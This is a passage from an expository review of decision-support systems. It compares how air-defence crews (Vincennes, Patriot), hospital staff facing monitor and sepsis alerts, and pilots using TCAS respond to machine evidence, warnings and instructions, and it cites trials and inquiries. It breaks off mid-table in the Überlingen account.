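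A machine that recommended action could have done better or worse than the adviser, depending on its inputs. The sensor data showed a steady climb, an airliner's code, a position inside the corridor and no sign of a fighter's radar. If the machine had used only that data, it would have been reasonable for it to recommend that the captain hold fire. But an operator had labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens, and a program that took the aircraft's type from that label would have presented the crew's error to them as new evidence.

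The program's rules could also have led it to recommend firing. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. The aircraft was thus presumed hostile until evidence showed otherwise. A machine that followed the same rule might have recommended firing at 20 miles, when Rogers was still waiting.

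The case for a clearer display is stronger, because it would have corrected a specific false belief without needing a rule for when to fire. The large screens that the captain and his advisers shared could not show altitude as it changed. To follow it, they had to look down at a small readout, compare several numbers and remember whether they were rising or falling. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe suggested also showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty also asked the Navy to find a way to make the identification query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the display to separate crucial information from the rest, so that officers would not have to keep looking back and forth between screens.

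Even so, the adviser had the correct altitude in front of him and did not look at it. Showing the altitude on the large screen would have helped only if somebody had noticed that it contradicted the voice reports, though that would have been more likely with several people facing the screen.

### TADMUS: a better display, measured

The shootdown led the Navy to start a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the displays the programme produced for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, who together direct the ship's defence.

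Earlier analyses had found that these officers rarely compare a list of options. In 87% of the exchanges about what was happening, they matched events to patterns they had seen before, and in 12% they built a story to explain unfamiliar events. They chose 94% of their actions by recognising a tactic that fitted the rules of engagement. In simulations with the Navy's existing equipment, other experienced teams made the same kinds of errors as the Vincennes crew. They confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first judgement of a threat whatever they learned later.

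The designers decided that the new system should support decisions without automating them and should not filter or heavily process the data. One panel plotted an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship and replayed its path, so an officer could see a climb without remembering earlier numbers. It also showed the distances at which the aircraft and the ship could hit each other. In the version developed after the main experiment, an arrow next to each altitude shows whether it is rising or falling.

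Other panels went beyond evidence. One showed an assessment of the threat, the evidence for and against it, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming it was armed, which a friendly pilot could check. Another showed the actions that the ship's standing orders called for and the best time for each. This comes close to a recommendation, although the actions came from plans the crew already had.

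Eight expert teams tested an early version of the system in a simulator. Each team went through two peacekeeping scenarios with its usual displays and two with the new system added. In each scenario, many ambiguous aircraft and ships appeared in a short time. Morrison and colleagues found that teams using the new system identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams with the new system were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but they did not issue more warnings or point their fire-control radar at more aircraft.

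The teams also talked less, exchanging less sensor data by voice and having less need to clarify an aircraft's speed or altitude. This is directly relevant to the Vincennes, where a false altitude spread by voice while the consoles showed the correct one. Teams asked slightly more questions about ambiguous orders, apparently because they had become more careful about which track they meant, but this difference could be due to chance.

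These results support better displays, but they do not settle whether to add recommendations, because no team tried a version that recommended firing or holding fire. The experiment compared the new system as a whole with the old equipment, so it could not separate the effects of the individual panels. The results also omit how often teams fired at harmless aircraft, the measure most relevant to Flight 655. Officers rated the list of evidence for and against highly for avoiding such mistakes, but they used it less than the panels they could read at a glance and found it most helpful when they had time to spare.

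### Patriot's two modes

Patriot left less of the decision to its crews. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies a track and helps with the engagement, but a person must authorise firing. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because a nuclear war would already have begun. Patriot's missiles fly lower, through air that friendly aircraft also use. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews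 had to intercept ballistic missiles that came too fast for people to control each step. Hawley's main complaint is that the automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, so operators have few chances to influence what the computer does.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, reviewed how Patriot performed in the 2003 war. Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. Eight interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Meanwhile, allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each missile.

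### The Tornado, the F-16 and the F/A-18

In March 2003 a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile while the jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot crew fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world rather than the much narrower threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent matched those criteria. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed, so it gave no friendly reply. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment and had poor information about other aircraft in the area.

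According to the British summary, the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts the time at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the US Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The longer figure may cover the whole encounter and the shorter one only the final decision. The British inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the aircraft had really been a missile, but it was also the crew's best chance of discovering the mistake.

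Soon afterwards, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, which shows that people could also misidentify Patriot. The Defense Science Board counts this as a third friendly-fire incident.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had crews put the launchers on standby while the computer stayed in automatic mode. This meant that a launch needed approval, rather than going ahead unless someone vetoed it. In April, Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to radio interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire, and one did. The interceptor, searching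 for a missile with its onboard seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The standby rule failed because a single order both prepared the launchers and approved an engagement. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. A message on his screen warning that "ready" would cause an immediate launch might have saved the pilot, and it would have required no judgement about the track.

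The Air Force, which had overall control of Patriot in the war, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask for permission. No more ballistic missiles came during that war, so the restriction did no harm in it.

### Five causes

Hawley reported in 2007 that two of the eleven Patriot engagements by US units, or 18%, were fratricides. Measured against 41,000 sorties, those two losses look extremely rare. Both figures are correct, because with so many friendly aircraft flying, even a tiny error rate could produce two false engagements.

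The 18% average also combines two kinds of recommendation with different records. When US crews fired at what the system classified as a ballistic missile, the classification was right nine times out of ten. They fired only once at what it classified as an anti-radiation missile, and that target was the Tornado. One case is too few for a reliable error rate, but the system's good record in identifying ballistic missiles was no reason to trust it to identify anti-radiation missiles.

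Misclassification was the direct cause of the Tornado's loss. Hawley reports that Army tests had revealed such errors before the war, but that developers had not fully fixed them and operators had not learned about them in training. The cause of the F/A-18's loss is less clear. In his 2007 report, Hawley wrote that the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, but in 2017 he wrote that the track was false and the interceptor found the jet by chance. If the later, more detailed account is right, software that was better at telling aircraft from missiles might have saved the Tornado but not necessarily the F/A-18.

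**Missing identification signals.** The Defense Science Board said the military identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A working identification reply would probably have saved the Tornado. It would have helped the F/A-18 less, because the Patriot crew that shot it down had no track they thought might be an aircraft.

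Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft could not reliably share tracks or match tracks of the same object. The board wrote that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". These poor links mattered in both losses, probably most for the F/A-18, because another radar without the interference would have shown no missile. Officers had recognised the false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1980 in the same way, by checking other sensors.

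**Training.** The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" that left little room for judgement, and said Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley adds that the Army put inexperienced people in key posts. A crew that had practised with false tracks and broken identification equipment would have had more reason to doubt what it saw.

Hawley describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the war, complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". The operators showed this automation bias because the Army had taught them to behave this way, not because they were careless.

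### Where Hawley differs from the inquiries

The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, concluding that he had had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight. In his view, the crews had done what they were trained to do, and the real causes were decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Army had kept adding automation until operators were supervising a computer rather than running an engagement, but it had never worked out what they would need to know to overrule the computer.

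The Defense Science Board also looked beyond individuals. It blamed the identification system, the links between units, and Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control. Hawley agreed but doubted that this would be enough. He wrote in 2017 that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, and that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex system reliably, no matter how they are trained. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose the skill to step in when they seldom use it.

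Hawley's account has unusual support because he had warned about these dangers in a 1992 paper, which one of the Army's investigators later said had predicted everything that happened. But he is judging a system he spent much of his career on, and a theory of automation can make any accident look inevitable afterwards. The same crews, with the same training and trust in the system, intercepted nine ballistic missiles. Hawley thinks a highly automatic mode is necessary against large missile attacks. His case is strongest against using that mode when there are few targets and many friendly aircraft.

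Tests after the war support his doubts about an easy fix. The Army changed the software and tried a new coordination centre for each battalion, because it no longer thought two people in a van should run engagements. In a 2006 trial, Hawley's team still saw fratricides, and conditions that could cause them, far too often. Army evaluators concluded that operators of the new version needed more than the Army's training standard provided. By 2017, the Army was training operators to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley still considered the training too short.

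### The Army's way and the Navy's way

The 2003 losses are evidence against the Army's choice of automatic engagement as the default, at least in crowded skies, and support the Navy's preference for leaving decisions to the crew. The Army also copied a Navy idea, the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, for its new coordination centre.

But the Vincennes had such a centre, and it gave Rogers few independent checks because most of the team heard the same voice reports. One false identification shaped how they interpreted everything that followed. When an officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the ship's plan did not change. Adding people helps only if some of them look at the data themselves and can make the captain listen.

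The Navy's approach has also failed more recently. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after her crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, criticised the lack of joint training with the rest of the carrier group and of "forceful backup", meaning crew members had not done enough to challenge the mistake.

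In both cases, a quick comparison with a source that did not share the error would have helped. On the Vincennes, that source was a readout a few feet away, and a trend arrow on the main screen would have been enough to expose the false altitude. A Patriot crew needed another unit's radar, and no improvement to its own screen could replace a missing data link. Neither always following the machine nor always letting people decide would have prevented all these losses. The Vincennes crew might have spared Flight 655 by relying on the sensor data, but the Patriot crew relied on the computer's classification and killed the Tornado's crew.

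A recommendation could have included that comparison. Instead of "engage", Patriot might have displayed "engage: classified as anti-radiation missile, no other radar confirms". The crew would still have had very little time, but they would have known that the classification was unconfirmed. Against a ballistic missile about to land on a defended area, they might reasonably have fired anyway. Against an anti-radiation missile, they could instead have switched off the battery's radar to give the missile less to follow. That would have left the area briefly undefended, which is far less serious than shooting down a friendly aircraft.

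### When the evidence itself points the wrong way

In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's accident investigators reported that the crew had moved the unit and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing out of Tehran's airport therefore appeared to be approaching from a different direction. The operator tried to contact his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without permission. The Canadian government, many of whose citizens and residents died, has criticised Iran for offering little evidence to support this account.

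If the account is right, withholding a recommendation would not have helped, because the operator's evidence was already false and a recommendation based on the same bearings would have shared the error. The operator could have found the error by comparing his screen with civilian radar, which would have shown an airliner that was missing from his screen and no aircraft at the position of the apparent threat.

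## Sounding an alarm without saying what to do: hospital monitors and sepsis warnings

A nurse in intensive care can hear an alarm every few minutes, while an air-defence crew may go years without having to decide whether to fire. Most hospital alarms report a patient's condition and leave staff to decide what to do. Hospitals therefore have the largest record of how people respond to warnings that come without advice.

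### From heartbeat to nurse

Electrodes on the patient's chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, and software in the bedside monitor finds the heartbeats and calculates the heart rate. If the rate stays below a lower limit or above an upper limit for a few seconds, the monitor sounds an alarm. A nurse then has to look at the screen or go to the patient and decide whether to do anything.

In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five intensive care units at a San Francisco hospital in March 2013. One beep could mean that blood oxygen had fallen below 90%, and two beeps that the heart rate was below 50 or above 130. If the heart seemed to have stopped, the monitor repeated three beeps until someone silenced it. None of the alarms proposed a treatment. Some reported only evidence, such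 as a heart rate of 134, while others gave an assessment, because the software also named abnormal rhythms from the pattern of the heartbeats.

Nurses could adjust many of the settings for each patient. One patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit. Over six days the monitor produced more than 30,000 alarms about the rhythm and the rate, or about 211 an hour. Raising the limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have removed most of the noise, but nobody made these changes.

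### How many alarms, and how many are true

The monitors of the 461 patients produced about 2.56 million alarms in 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Nurse-researchers checked 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one type of slow rhythm. One patient, whose heartbeats gave a weak signal in most of the recordings, caused 45% of the checked alarms, so the average may overstate the problem for a typical patient.

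Even a nurse who looked at the screen could find it hard to recognize a false alarm. Movement such as brushing teeth can look like ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. In one example, six of the seven available recordings showed this false rhythm and the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen normally displayed only two of the seven, both of which showed the false rhythm.

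True alarms often needed no action either. Guidelines call for treating ventricular tachycardia in hospital only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. One patient had 334 true alarms for it, but an implanted device ended each episode. Among the other patients, only 12 of 168 true alarms were for episodes that lasted that long. Including false alarms, the monitors sounded almost 300 times for each episode that needed treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, so nurses could not safely ignore ventricular tachycardia alarms altogether.

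Newer counts are also high. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* reports 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments in two months of 2023, or between 10 and 18 per nurse per hour. About 85% were technical alarms, which signal problems such as a loose sensor. A 2026 review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reports that 72% to 99% of intensive-care alarms needed no action in earlier studies, and up to 94% in recent ones.

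One study cited in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* seems to contradict this, because it found that 71% of alarms were valid and only 15% were false. But a valid alarm can signal a real dip in oxygen that corrects itself in seconds, so nurses could face mostly valid alarms and still have little reason to act on them.

### How nurses respond

Alarm fatigue is when staff respond slowly or not at all to alarms after hearing many that needed no action. Drew and colleagues describe a 2010 case in which a patient's heart stopped after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

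Fatigue is only part of the explanation, because nurses may not have time to answer every alarm. At two minutes each, 187 alarms from a single bed would take a nurse more than six hours a day. Nurses have to skip some alarms and need a way to choose which.

The Swedish data suggest that nurses choose which alarms to answer first by urgency. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for the most urgent clinical alarms and 132 seconds for the less urgent ones. Confirmation also slowed as alarms became more frequent. With 50 more alarms an hour, the median would rise by about ten seconds for less urgent alarms but by less than half a second for urgent ones. These are associations, and a busy hour could slow nurses down for reasons other than the number of alarms. Confirming an alarm also doesn't prove that anyone checked the patient.

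Nurses' own accounts support this. In a survey described in *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, 28 of 33 nurses in São Paulo said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that nurses on a children's ward ignored the monitors, changed the alarm limits or turned the alarm off. Training helps somewhat. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive-care nurses investigated and dealt with 39% of alarms before training and 47% afterwards. They silenced, delayed or ignored the rest, or switched them off without finding the cause.

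### Waiting before sounding the alarm

Delaying an alarm can keep brief changes from reaching the nurse. In one of the San Francisco units, monitors checked for a sign that the heart muscle was getting too little blood. This sign is medically important if it lasts at least a minute, but 91% of the 6,196 alarms for it lasted less than that, so a one-minute delay would have prevented them.

A 30-second delay for ventricular tachycardia would also have removed most of the alarms that needed no treatment. But the alarm would have sounded half a minute later in each of the 12 life-threatening episodes, so long delays suit problems that develop slowly.

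*From perception to response*, a 2026 review, describes a wearable monitor that sent an alert only after a measurement had been abnormal for 14 minutes, so a heart rate above the limit for 13 minutes would have produced no alert. It gave a median of 4.5 alerts per patient per day, although its patients were probably less ill than those in intensive care. Of 972 alerts, 878 were technical and 94 were about a patient's condition. Reviewers judged 33 of those 94 true, 41 false and 20 unclear, so even after the long wait only about a third were clearly true.

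### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis warning software reads the patient's health record, calculates a risk score and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. A doctor then has to decide whether the patient has sepsis and whether to order blood tests, fluids and antibiotics.

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health-record software, introduced a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent validation in 2021 found that the model caught only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic had released a second version by the end of 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, with the alert threshold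 set in each system so that the model caught 60% of cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged then developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

The threshold that achieved this was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that the score is also not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A doctor who sees only the score therefore can't compare it with the kind of action threshold described earlier.

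Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently in nine hospitals, without showing clinicians the results. At one threshold it caught 82% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 19% of other patients. Suppose 1,000 patients come to a hospital with these rates and 30 of them develop sepsis:

| | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 25 | 187 | 212 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 783 | 788 |

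Staff have to check about 8.5 patients to find one with sepsis, which takes about 42 minutes at five minutes per check. This seems worth it, since about one in ten of the patients with sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital.

But the table counts each patient only once, while the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to answer or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. At five minutes per alert, that is 105 to 175 minutes per case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the work but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

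### Did the warnings help patients?

*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes a large trial of a sepsis alert in five Saudi hospitals. The alert appeared when a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, at least 22 breaths a minute, or reduced consciousness. The message read "possible sepsis alert". The nurse had to inform a doctor, who had to record whether the patient's condition was consistent with sepsis. The medical team decided on treatment, although the hospitals also trained staff to treat sepsis quickly.

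*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 45 wards began displaying sepsis alerts one after another, in random order. The trial compared 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts with 30,613 on wards where the alerts ran but were hidden. Within 12 hours of an alert, doctors on wards with visible alerts were about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids. After adjustment, patients on these wards had a 15% lower risk of dying in hospital within 90 days.

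The unadjusted death rates were almost identical, according to Critical Care Reviews. Because wards added the alert over time, patients with visible alerts tended to be admitted later in the Covid-19 pandemic, and about 12% of them had Covid-19 on admission, compared with 5% of the others. Adjusting for such changes is reasonable, but the benefit then depends on the statistical model. Patients on wards with visible alerts were more likely to receive new antibiotics after an alert (81% compared with 72%). They had slightly more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment.

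TREWS, a sepsis warning system from Johns Hopkins University, also gives clinicians a page where they can confirm, dismiss or pause the alert, with a separate section for ordering treatment (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

Patients whose clinicians responded to TREWS within three hours died less often than those whose clinicians did not. But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, rates this comparison at serious risk of bias. Clinicians may respond faster on better-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously ill, and either could affect survival. HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* reported in May 2026 that American regulators had cleared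 TREWS.

The CONCERN early warning system uses what nurses record, and how they record it, to predict any serious deterioration, not only sepsis. It shows only a green, yellow or red risk category, as Liu explains. NEJM Journal Watch describes a randomised trial of 74 hospital units in which units with CONCERN had significantly fewer deaths. Their patients also had a 25% higher risk of unplanned transfer to intensive care, according to Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*. Staff may have responded to the warnings by moving patients sooner.

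*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports that displaying heart patients' changing risk did not improve outcomes. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, which weakened the comparison. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes 11 New Jersey hospitals that sent alerts from a general deterioration score to rapid response teams. Deaths fell among high-risk patients, although other changes in care may have contributed.

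*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports the clearest test of prompting clinicians to treat. In this randomised trial, a computer paged clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of not receiving the recommended tests and treatment within three hours.

| System | What staff received | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi ward alert | "Possible sepsis" and a request to assess | 3.2% with it, 3.1% without; 15% lower risk after adjustment |
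| CONCERN | Low, medium or high risk | 0.55% with it, 0.95% without |
| Heart patients' display | Changing risk, with no alert in the trial's description | No improvement in patient outcomes |
| New Jersey alert | High-risk alert to a response team | 18.6%, down from 23.1% |
| TREWS | Sepsis alert with a section for ordering treatment | 3.3 percentage points lower after a response within three hours |
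| Sepsis paging | Prompt to complete recommended care | 8.4% with it, 8.3% without |

These results don't show that proposing treatment saves more lives than a bare warning. CONCERN, which only rated the risk, had the clearest reduction in deaths in a randomised trial. The paging trial was too small to show whether better adherence affected deaths. The systems also differ in their patients, their accuracy and how firmly hospitals required a response. None of the trials compared the same alert with and without a recommendation.

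It is easier to show that sepsis alerts speed up treatment than that they reduce deaths. In a Thai trial described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when an AI alert was in use, compared with about 60% under standard care.

### Ignoring warnings, with and without advice

Staff who receive many warnings that don't say what to do tend to develop their own rules for ignoring them. In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose the staff skip anyone who looks well, which removes 150 of the false alerts but also three true ones. They then check 59 patients and find 22 with sepsis, fewer than three checks per case. A hospital might reasonably choose that rule if it had measured the effect. But if each nurse follows their own version of it, the hospital can't tell how many cases the staff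 are missing.

Adding a recommendation doesn't remove the problem. In the paging trial, clinicians ordered the full set of recommended care for 30% of patients when they received a page, compared with 21% without one. The prompt made a real difference, but about 70% of the patients it concerned still did not get the full set of orders. Some of those decisions may have been right, since about 69% of the patients had no positive cultures. (Cultures can miss infections, so this doesn't prove that the patients were free of sepsis.)

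An older alert at the TREWS hospital also proposed an action. One doctor told Henry and colleagues that the alert was "irritating" because it kept recommending another blood test whenever someone opened the patient's chart, even after a clinician had ruled out sepsis. Advice can make alarm fatigue worse if the system repeats it regardless of how clinicians respond.

Henry and colleagues report that with other systems, clinicians typically respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, or hospitals need dedicated staff to handle them. With TREWS, clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89% of alerts. The system's treatment section may have helped, but so may other features. TREWS issued an alert only when there were signs of organ trouble that a doctor could verify, and clinicians could dismiss or pause it. TREWS also probably gave fewer false alarms than the old system, since fewer than one in five patients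 flagged by similar rules elsewhere had sepsis.

Interpreting a response rate also requires knowing what share of the alerts were true. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated. Not confirming the other 62% was correct wherever the patient did not have sepsis, so that figure alone doesn't show that clinicians overrode too many alerts. Clinicians err when they reject a true alert or act on a false one, but the 38% can't show how often either happened because it records their own judgements.

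People respond differently to a warning when it comes without advice. In the crisis-line experiment described earlier, a biased model influenced people less when it raised flags than when it made recommendations. Hospital staff who are similarly free to disregard a warning can spare patients unnecessary treatment, but they can also miss a true case.

The Saudi hospitals partly addressed this problem with a written rule for pausing alerts. Once a doctor recorded whether a patient's condition was consistent with sepsis, the system gave no further alerts for that patient for 24 hours if it was, or 12 hours if it wasn't. These pauses might be too long for some patients, but the hospitals could check what happened during them and change the rule, which they couldn't do with a nurse's private habit of ignoring alarms.

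## Giving a direct instruction: collision avoidance and defibrillators

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) instructs airline pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Pilots must comply unless doing so would endanger their aircraft, even if an air traffic controller has just ordered the opposite. An automated external defibrillator (AED) tells a bystander with no medical training whether to give someone an electric shock to the heart. Both machines save lives by leaving people little to decide, but unclear rules about TCAS's authority contributed to a mid-air collision that killed 71 people in 2002.

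### From a radio reply to "climb"

Controllers normally keep aircraft apart, and TCAS is the last line of defence when they fail. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The time a reply takes gives the distance, and a series of replies shows the closing speed. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time to closest approach. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German inquiry into the 2002 collision near Überlingen, records that one minute before impact, the TCAS on one airliner measured 11.97 nautical miles to the other. The closing speed was 718 knots, which covers that distance in 60 seconds.

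The first warning is a traffic advisory, which comes 20 to 48 seconds before a possible collision. A voice announces "traffic, traffic", and a display shows where the other aircraft is and how far above or below. The advisory is mostly evidence. Pilots should look for the other aircraft and get ready, but Paulson (2002), in *ACAS Safety Letter*, told them not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb", "descend" or "level off", but never an instruction to turn.

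If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends, if possible without their flight paths crossing. At Überlingen the Boeing was up to 50 feet lower than the other aircraft, so TCAS ordered its crew to descend. Pilots have five seconds to react and should then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. If that isn't enough, TCAS can order a faster rate or, under some conditions, reverse the direction.

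Near the ground, where obeying an instruction could itself be dangerous, TCAS only reports evidence, in the form of traffic advisories. The system on the Tupolev in the Überlingen collision was designed to stop giving resolution advisories below 900 feet during a descent.

### How often pilots follow it

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace to judge, in two ways, how pilots responded to 1,176 resolution advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski work for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic.

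| Response after 8 seconds | Strict test | Test allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or none | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

To pass the strict test, an aircraft must have reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. A pilot in level flight who reacts to "climb" in exactly five seconds and accelerates as the manual expects needs 8.1 seconds, so even a correct response would fail. Most of the "opposite" responses came from pilots who were climbing or descending fast and had not yet levelled off. The second test is fairer, and it shows that pilots very rarely go the wrong way but often do too little. They followed only 30% of orders to climb and 34% of orders to descend.

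Pilots report better compliance. *TCAS RA Survey* estimates from their answers that they fail to follow about 11% of advisories. This figure may be lower because pilots count a weak response as following. Their most common reason for not following an advisory, given in 45% of cases, was that they could see the other aircraft or had already avoided it. But Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitude, where pilots are less likely to see each other, so this can't be the whole explanation.

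Compliance seems to matter in close encounters. Pilots who followed an order to descend passed an average of 407 feet above or below the other aircraft, compared with 295 feet for those who responded too weakly and 60 feet for those who went the wrong way. These averages come from only 18 cases, two of them wrong-way responses.

One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, and Airbus offers a function that does this. It also offers one that slows an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned altitude, which prevents some unnecessary advisories.

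### How much risk it removes

EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compared TCAS with its successor, ACAS Xa, in millions of simulated close encounters. Without either system, the simulations produced 3,835 near collisions, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. TCAS cut that number to about 4.9%, or roughly 190, and ACAS Xa cut it to between 3.7% and 4.2%. When both aircraft were equipped and both pilots obeyed, the figure was below 0.2% with either system.

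These figures assume that pilots react as the manual expects, so the real reduction must be smaller. EUROCONTROL considers the risk from the system's logic very low compared with the risk from pilots who don't follow its orders. Even when one of the two pilots ignored the order, the risk with ACAS Xa was up to 47% lower than with TCAS.

The designers of ACAS Xa set penalties for collisions, alerts and changes of direction, and a computer worked out in advance which advisory had the lowest expected penalty in each situation. This is the action threshold described earlier, applied to millions of possible encounters. On recorded European traffic, ACAS Xa issued 60% fewer resolution advisories than TCAS. But in 13 of 86 very close encounters, it gave no order to change course vertically, compared with two for TCAS. It also did slightly worse than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft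 had a system. EUROCONTROL accepted these drawbacks because the overall risk fell.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both planes and a delayed airliner on another screen while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone system and the conflict warning on his display.

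| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
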